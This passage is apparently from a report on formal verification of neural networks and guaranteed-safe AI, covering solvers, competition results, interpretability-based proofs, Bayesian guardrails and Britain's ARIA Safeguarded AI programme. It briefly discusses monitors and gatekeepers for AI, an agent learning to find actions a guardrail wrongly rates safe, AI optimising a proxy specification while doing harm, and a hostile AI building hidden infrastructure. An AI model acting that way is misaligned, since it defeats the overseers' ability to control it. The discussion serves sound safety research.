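Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. ReLU is not linear, so the solver gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Meanwhile it keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often determines which case applies to other neurons. In the tests, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the case for all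 the rest.

Marabou, a later solver from largely the same group, works on similar principles and accepts more types of network. Exact solvers like these always reach an answer eventually, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Its designers added checks on the rounding error but said these did not guarantee a correct result.

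The CROWN family of tools starts from cheap bounds instead. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. For any z between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If we use this line for both neurons in the example, we get

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x's cancel, so we get the exact maximum without splitting anything. Interval arithmetic could not do this because it discards x at the first step.

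The lines do not always fit ReLU closely. At z = 0, the upper line gives one half but ReLU gives 0, and in a deep network such gaps can add up until the bound is useless. The current tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bound as much as it can. If that is not enough, it splits the problem into two cases by the sign of a neuron's input, computes new bounds for each, and drops any case in which the bound already proves the claim. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, suits graphics processors because they can handle many cases at once. If time runs out before the claim is settled, the tool returns "unknown".

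*Randomized smoothing* uses only the network's outputs, without analysing its internals. We add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy and take a vote. If the image changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how far the image can move. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has at least a share p_A of the vote, and every other label has at most p_B, then the winner stays the same for any change smaller than the *certified radius*

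R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. To measure the size of a change, we square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 300 noisy copies all get the same label. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that this label's true share is at least 99%. That gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. In a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that radius covers changing any one value from its minimum to its maximum, or changing all of them at once, but only by less than one brightness step out of 255.

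The usual weakness of the 3/n rule, that tests may not resemble real use, doesn't arise here because whoever runs the test also chooses the noise. But the result is a probabilistic bound, it applies to the vote and not to the original network, and every answer requires hundreds or thousands of runs. The method's advantage is that it works on a network of any size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and his colleagues could certify the right label for 49% of test images against any change smaller than 0.5.

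### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each. It scores five options: carry on, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly.

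An earlier version of the certification process relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues pointed out that these simulations could not rule out bad advice between the simulated points, and used Reluplex to check ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in a certain range of positions. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked, taking about 11 minutes each on average. Other properties were much harder to check, and one took 50 hours for a single network.

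Reluplex was run on 171 combinations of a property and a network. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were to the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks broke this rule because they were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. People later decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

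The remaining counterexample exposed a real error. When the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left", the network was supposed either to repeat that advice or to declare the conflict over. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown the same error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex could equally have found an error that the simulations had missed.

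None of the ten properties rules out a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move after the advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other researchers' work on the motion of the aircraft, but did not do so.

### What the tools can do in 2026

The running times above are now out of date. Since 2020 the field has held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every team's tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven took part in July 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

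The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.32 seconds for the property that had taken Reluplex 11 hours. It also found one in 0.37 seconds for the single-network property on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but the methods matter too, since a deliberately simple tool that used CROWN's bounds without any splitting solved only half of the 186.

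The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. The network's size makes this result seem closer to modern AI than it is, because some of the problems allowed a change to only one pixel, which probably settles the signs of most neurons. The difficulty of a proof depends on how many neurons have undecided signs, and therefore on the size of the region of allowed inputs as well as the size of the network.

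Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply inputs together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The ViT benchmark contains two vision transformers, which its designers shrank to at most 76,000 parameters each to make verification easier. On these, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this is weak evidence that it works. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always reported "proved" would also have scored 100%.

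*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a tool can prove that a network gives the correct label under every allowed change to the image. In Ladner and colleagues' report, Konstantin Kaulen gives figures for networks that he trained with the latest methods for making such proofs easier. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet of slightly larger ones in 200. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each image.

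| Pictures and network | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 2 steps out of 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard network | 1 step out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

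Training for provability lowers accuracy a lot, since ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The first two rows also show the tool limiting what can be proved. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust. If all the unresolved images turned out to be safe, its figure would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

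The proofs are less trustworthy than one might expect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a tool that reports that none exists usually supplies no certificate, in the sense used earlier, for an outsider to check. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, while networks run on rounded ones, so a proof can fail very close to the boundary. The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs.

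The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It relies on published ideas, including adjustable lines like CROWN's. A funder might conclude that this field's software is now cheap to replace, and that the field's lasting value is in its methods.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

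The tools described so far don't require understanding how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether such understanding would make proofs shorter. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use a network's learned numbers to work out what algorithm it runs.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied 151 very small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. Because there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, a network's accuracy can be proved by trying them all, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

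The networks used a simple algorithm. A transformer has an *attention* mechanism, which determines how much weight each part of the input gets. In these networks, increasing a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually got most of the weight. The network then copied whatever had the most weight. The order of the numbers had little effect.

This explanation allows a much shorter proof. Because the network takes a weighted average and nearly ignores order, the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that might cause an error. If no single such number can cause an error, even in the worst ordering, a mixture of them can't either. This proof took about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that relied on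 more of the explanation took about two million operations but guaranteed only 70%.

The networks were just as accurate in every case, but the guarantee fell because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

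This makes compact proofs useful as a test of explanations, even for someone with no interest in the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case bound, then checking how tight the bound is and how much computation it took. An explanation that merely sounds right will do badly on this test. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it in 2024 to networks that had learned a kind of abstract algebra. They could not get a useful bound from previously published explanations. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

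The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Parts of a trained network look like noise, and nobody can explain them. Suppose 100 such parts can each push the output up or down by 1. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. A proof cannot assume that they are random, so it must allow for a total of 100. In a large network, this allowance soon outweighs everything else. This failure is informative because it gives a specific reason why better explanations alone may not lead to proofs about large models. It is also part of the case for estimates without proof, which the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, is trying to develop.

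Later work on larger models has had to relax the standard. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's prediction of the next word stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method multiplies an estimate of the error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, random trials and deliberate attacks found no wrong certificates in 450 cases. However, at one setting, the share of predictions it could certify fell from 54% to 40%. A safety factor chosen this way may work well in practice, but it rests on testing rather than proof.

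### A small region is not the same as safety

The main objection to this research is about what the proofs show, so faster tools would not remove it. Many of the proofs establish *local robustness*, which means that for a given image x, the label stays the same for every image x′ in which no colour value differs from x by more than some small ε. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover images outside that region, such as one of the same road sign from a different angle or half covered in snow.

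Researchers have tried to use more natural regions, with limited success. One set of 100 problems in the 2026 competition concerns small movements of a robot's camera. The winner solved 99 of them, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Katz and colleagues also defined a *global* version of robustness, which covers all inputs at once, but they could prove it only for small networks.

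For language models the difficulty is more basic, because nobody knows how to write the specification. The closest thing in the competition is the safeNLP benchmark. Part of it concerns a small classifier that should recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The designers took such questions, reworded them without changing the meaning, and used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then drew a box around the lists for each question's variations. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in each box.

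Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, some of which came from a similar collection of medical questions. The tools proved 418 and found counterexamples to 662. It is hard to know what either figure means for a real conversation. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A way of asking the question that the designers didn't think of may also fall outside the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or what the chatbot says next. All this work is about recognizing one type of question, and there is no box to draw for a requirement such as "do not deceive the user".

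Defenders of the field can reply that many systems do have a usable specification, especially small controllers for machines. The cersyve problem set covers control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the whole state of the system. A network called a *safety certificate* marks some of those states as safe. The tools have to prove or refute that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. This is the same argument as for the traffic lights, and it covers the full range of states, not only states near a few examples. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

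These proofs include a mathematical description of how the machine moves, so they are only as reliable as that description. In another set of problems, two tools settled every question about whether a controller for a small drone was stable, but the drone was represented by a neural network trained to imitate one. The next agenda, guaranteed safe AI, is about guarantees that depend on such a world model.

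A small, verifiable network may also help control one that is too large to verify. A *run-time monitor* is a simple component that watches a complicated one and overrides it when it is about to break a rule. The safeNLP proposal is similar, with verified classifiers that screen what goes into a larger language system. A monitor protects only against what it can recognise, so a verified monitor for a language model would again lack a full specification to be verified against. Monitors make more sense for an aircraft or a robot arm, whose limits engineers can write down.

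Verification tools are also good at finding errors, which is useful even when they can't complete a proof. On a set of 45 problems about networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any property, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Each counterexample is an image that a developer can inspect and use for retraining. Ordinary attack methods also find many such images, often with less computation. Exhaustive search is most valuable for finding the errors those methods miss and for showing when none remain.

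This seems a good defence of the research as engineering, but it gives much less support to the hope that the same methods will eventually prove a frontier model safe. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than anything in the competition, and a tool that could handle them would still need a precise statement of what to prove.

### Who uses these proofs

The aviation industry has shown the clearest interest. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a set of problems about networks that predict how much longer a component will last. An engineer would recognise some of the properties, such as that the prediction should move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed networks that help plan the flow of electricity through a power grid. The task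 is to determine how badly a plan could violate physical limits, and the winning tool solved 68 of the 69 problems.

These examples show that engineers can state useful properties of real types of network and check whether they hold, but not that any verified network is in service. The ACAS Xu networks were prototypes, and the competition's organisers note that contributors simplified some of the other networks so that the tools could handle them.

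Regulators have long accepted formal proofs as part of the evidence for conventional flight software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aviation software standard, sets out how a proof can replace some tests. Neural networks fit this system badly because certification normally requires a company to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for a number learned in training. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on how formal methods could help. This suggests that the regulator takes the methods seriously, though approving an aircraft because of them would be a much bigger step.

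Most of this work would probably have happened without money from a charity concerned with AI safety. Intel partly paid for Reluplex. The organisers of the 2026 competition acknowledge support from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the American defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation, and two companies paid for the computing. Aircraft makers and armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable controllers, and would go on paying for them. Compact proofs are probably different, because few people outside AI safety were trying to turn explanations of neural networks into theorems. These proofs have so far worked only on toy networks, but they have given interpretability researchers a demanding test of whether they understand a network as well as they claim.

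## Guaranteed safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

A proof about a neural network usually covers only the network's outputs, but harm depends on what those outputs do in the world. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for guarantees that also cover those effects. In the 2024 paper that named it, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed checking an AI's behaviour against a world model before relying on the AI, and requiring a proof or a firm limit on the risk.

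The lead author, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), was also putting the idea into practice at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and is due to end in 2027. By late 2026 ARIA had cancelled one of the three parts of the original plan, redirected another, and publicly explained why.

### One action, three checks

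Suppose a hospital lets an AI manage its stock of a drug. The AI proposes ordering more from two suppliers at once when 80 doses are left.

The world model describes what could follow. The hospital uses at most 10 doses a day. An order arrives within seven days unless the supplier fails, which happens one time in 1,000, and the two suppliers fail independently.

The specification is that the chance of running out before new stock arrives must be no more than one in a million.

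The verifier then compares the two. In seven days the hospital uses at most 70 doses, so it can run out only if both suppliers fail. The chance of that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The verifier accepts the proposal, and this calculation is the certificate. If the AI had proposed waiting until 60 doses were left, the verifier would have rejected it, because at 10 doses a day the hospital would run out after six days, even if both orders arrived on the seventh.

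Nobody has to understand the AI that made the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues think the world model will often be easier to understand than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The limit of 10 doses a day reflects how they would account for human behaviour. An accurate and readable model of that behaviour would itself amount to a human-level AI, so they suggest that the world model should list everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the verifier should cover every case. The drawback is that the AI has to be more cautious. If the hospital might use 15 doses a day, the AI has to reorder at 105.

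The paper ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | A neural network that simulates the world but that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the proof holds in every possible world |
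| Specification (0 to 7) | A pool of human judges decides what is safe | A logical formula in which neural networks define terms such as "pedestrian" | A complete statement of everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that break the system | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

One system can mix levels. For example, it might have a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser one of its users. Only the top three levels of verifier provide strong guarantees, and the hospital's calculation would qualify.

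Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to keep checking the world model after deployment. If the hospital uses 12 doses in a day, the model is wrong, and a simple backup, such as a fixed weekly order, should take over from the AI.

### The stronger proposal of 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building powerful AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The 2024 paper, which they co-authored, is milder and treats proofs as one part of a portfolio that includes testing.

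In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the proofs extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and will reveal tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Some of the products would be useful even if nobody built the full system, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or an AI chip that works only in a permitted place and has a remote off switch.

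They would also replace some neural networks with ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's algorithm and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then proved that this program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but uses it to argue that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

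Such a law would make sense only if somebody could eventually comply with it, and that depends mostly on the world model.

### A 1% doubt about the model

The hospital's bound assumes that its suppliers fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this assumption, or another part of the model, is wrong in a way that makes the proof worthless. The hospital can then guarantee only that the risk is at most

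0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is 1%, or 10,000 times the certified risk. Even if the verifier lowered its own bound to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1%. To guarantee a total risk of one in a million, the hospital would need the chance that its model is wrong to be about that small. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would require three million similar models that had all turned out to be right.

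The 1% is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. If a wrong model leads to a shortage only one time in 100, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. But that "one time in 100" has to come from experience or judgement, which the proof was meant to improve on.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models will be uncertain and want the verifier to account for this. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing them into a world model at least lets others challenge them. This is a good reply, because a hospital that had only tested the AI for a year would also be relying on its suppliers not to fail together, probably without noticing.

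Another of their replies is less convincing. They argue that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a plan that works half the time could be dangerous, while a certificate may need an error rate as low as one in a million. The AI also only needs to model what its plan depends on, whereas the verifier has to consider everything that could go wrong.

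### Listening to the most worried theory

One way to allow for a wrong model is to use many models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of models that represent different theories of the world. One model is correct, but nobody knows which. If each model is used to estimate the risk of an action, the highest estimate must be at least as high as the correct model's, so it is a safe upper bound on the risk.

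However, almost any action is disastrous under some theory. The paper therefore weights each theory by how plausible it is given the evidence, and ignores theories whose weight is too small. Suppose the hospital has three theories about its suppliers.

| Theory | Weight | Risk of running out |
|---|---|---|
| The suppliers are independent | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| They share a haulage firm | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
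| They share a factory that is about to close | 1% | 1 in 2 |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is about 0.5%. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least plausible and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest risk under any theory they keep. If α is 5%, they drop the factory theory and the bound is 1 in 1,000, but if α is 0.5%, they keep it and the bound rises to 1 in 2.

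The right α depends on p, the weight the true theory had before any evidence came in. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the bound, however long the system runs. If p is 10% and the hospital wants 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), α has to be below 0.1%. The factory theory stays, and the hospital should reject the AI's proposal.

The proof works like an argument about gambling. Someone who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, since otherwise the game would pay out more than it took in, on average. Similarly, when the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's weight does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Misleading evidence is therefore unlikely ever to push the true theory's weight below δ × p. A theory with a weight above α always stays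 on the list, because the combined weight it is compared with is never more than 1.

This bound holds after any finite amount of data, so it is a strong guarantee by the definition used here. A simpler bound in the same paper, for independent observations, holds only after enough data, with no general formula for how much is enough. Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. If there is a 1% chance that it isn't, the overall guarantee goes back to about 1%.

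The method can handle definitions of harm that the data cannot distinguish. As long as nobody falsifies the records, "the hospital ran out" and "the computer recorded that the hospital ran out" predict the same data, so no amount of data can show which definition the system should use. With a small enough α, the system keeps both, and if either counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can block the first attempt.

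The drawback is overcaution. Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game in which an agent repeatedly chose among up to ten options. The payoffs depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, which gave 1,024 possible theories, and the game exploded and killed the agent if a payoff was too high. When α was close to zero, the agent rarely died, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories. For 95% confidence in this game, the theorem requires α to be below about one in 20,000, which is well into the cautious range.

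In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop what he calls *Scientist AI*. This system would explain and predict without having goals of its own, and it could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. The 2024 paper lists six open problems in building such a guardrail, including how to calculate the weights when a full theory of the world is too large to handle, and how to make an ordinary-language idea of harm precise enough to assign it a probability. A neural network would probably have to estimate the bound, and the theorem does not cover the network's errors. An agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

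### Freezing water and other people's servers

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. He added that even if they had one, nobody could collect good enough data on the starting conditions to prove much about an AI acting in the real world. He was puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades.

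Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physicists do know the fundamental laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify.

Another commenter objected that knowing the laws of physics is not enough, because someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. In practice, engineers rely on measurements and overbuild to allow for effects they cannot derive. A third commenter defended Omohundro only on the point that an unlimited computer could calculate the right freezing point from the known laws, but thought that the most detailed simulations could handle only about two nuclear particles, while an oxygen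 nucleus has 16.

A verifier needs a model it can compute with, so Dickson seems right on this point about biology and most of the outside world. Omohundro's reply works better for machines that engineers can keep simple, such as a lock or a chip.

Harm is hard to specify even when no physics is involved. One commenter asked how anybody could prove that a series of normal requests from a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Proving that a program is harmless requires a description of everything it might affect, whereas proving that it is secure requires a description of the program itself.

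Biology has both problems. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues make two proposals about DNA, and this criticism applies only to the broader one, which is to prove that a synthesiser will refuse anything that could be used to harm human health. That proof needs a model of the human body. Proving that the synthesiser will refuse certain known pathogens needs only a list of them and a rule for matching sequences to it.

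Developers could specify something easier to measure than harm, but an AI that optimises hard for that measure may satisfy it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that most approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what they want, and that AI can help write and criticise specifications. This comparison makes their approach look better than it should, because a developer who trains a model on examples of good behaviour does not need a definition precise enough for a proof.

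Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental, partly because checking a system's meaning is NP-complete even in a simplified version. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and the best tools still solve many of the cases engineers care about.

It is also unclear whether developers would use such a system. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that a developer who did this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most of the cost is in writing good specifications and building scalable tools, which only has to be done once, and that checking each new AI system should then be fairly cheap. But the first developer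 to adopt the approach would still have to wait for the specifications while competitors released their models. Tegmark's law would solve this if enough countries passed it, because every developer would have to wait.

When asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware that AI attackers cannot break. A commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

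Omohundro also cited experts who correctly expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. That ability makes verification much easier, but it does not supply the world model or the specification, the parts the critics worried about.

### How ARIA's plan changed

ARIA published its first plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, and work began in the middle of that year. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks the AI's proposals much as the verifier did for the hospital.

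The plan was to create the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and certificates, and to adapt frontier AI to use them. It also included trying out the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA divided much of the funding into stages. It offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and its user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice. For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) first offered grants to up to five teams. Each grant was enough to pay one or two people for three and a half months while they wrote a full proposal. One nonprofit would then receive £18 million for work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

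ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025, davidad said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would probably not select any applicant. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they should stop at once. This had not occurred to davidad, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA later moved the £18 million to tooling, its new name for the languages and software.

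Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the physical-world applications, though it let the first-phase projects finish. These projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat. ARIA's stated reason, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, is that progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". *Dual-use* means useful for both good and harmful purposes. ARIA does not explain further, but presumably a safer way to deploy dangerous models does less good if such models are also openly available.

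Davidad then became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

Ammann says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and control systems that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. The guarantees now mainly cover what AI produces, and the AI itself needs no guarantee. Ammann adds that how much help people can get from AI will still depend on how reliable and well aligned it is.

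ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals, dated 20 May, offered £20 million for this. ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams" to build and verify security software, and one independent "Red Team" to attack it. The teams would work in eight-week cycles. The Blue Teams would build and verify software for six weeks, the Red Team would spend a week trying to break it to expose gaps in the specifications and assumptions, and everyone would then have a week to review the results and choose the next target. HACMS, an American military programme whose verified software withstood expert attackers, is an encouraging precedent.

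### What the programme had produced by late 2026

Most of the visible output is theory. ARIA gave grants to 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. Engineers describe a power station, a queue of customers and a computer program in different mathematical languages. The aim is a common foundation for combining these descriptions. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory that led to the database language SQL.

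ARIA asked the theory teams for a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. In May 2026 the programme was still aiming to deliver it. ARIA's *Funded projects* list later marked at least seven of the 22 projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory, which continued agent foundations, and a project on the core representation. "Closed" may just mean that a grant had reached its planned end.

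Ammann's reading list also includes CatColab, an online tool from the Topos Institute for building formal models together. Topos Research UK holds one of the theory grants. Ammann gives no figures for how many people use CatColab or the programme's other tools.

Several projects work on *neural certificates*, a family that includes the safety certificates in the verification competition. The idea comes from physics. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy, so we know without tracing its path that it must settle at the bottom. For a system with some randomness, a neural network can give every state a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every harmful state. If the verifier can prove that the score never rises on average from one step to the next, the gambling argument applies again, and a system that starts with a score of one in a million has at most a one-in-a-million chance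 of ever reaching a harmful state. Writing such a score by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but a network can learn one from examples.

Researchers were developing neural certificates before ARIA's programme began. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who now lead ARIA projects, published a method for one kind with colleagues in 2021. ARIA can claim more credit for work on combining certificates. In an April 2026 paper, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead ARIA projects, studied how to build a certificate for a large system from certificates for its parts. This would be valuable if it worked in practice, because finding a certificate directly for a whole power grid may be hopeless.

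The project closest to having outside users is SAILS, led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified uses for verified AI. ARIA says that SAILS is working with industrial partners to build and test systems. Such partnerships are better evidence of demand than a list of possible applications, though they don't yet show that any company relies on the results. ARIA had tried to involve customers from the start. Innovate UK Business Connect reported that, under ARIA's original applications call, organisations without their own research team could sign up as end users and help to design a product.

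The cybersecurity call's first deadline was 1 July 2026. ARIA planned to notify the winners by the end of that month, with work starting on 1 September. On its latest funding page, ARIA still promised to name them "in the coming months". A second round for Blue Teams closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Even a team that started on time would have finished only one full cycle by then, so it is too early to expect much verified software from this part of the programme.

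The programme therefore has industrial partners and much new mathematics, but no documented case of an outside organisation depending on its tools. Ammann lists how to encourage use after 2027 as an open question. The lack of documented outside use is a serious gap for a programme meant to create infrastructure for others, though unsurprising while the common language is unfinished.

### Staged funding and the original goal

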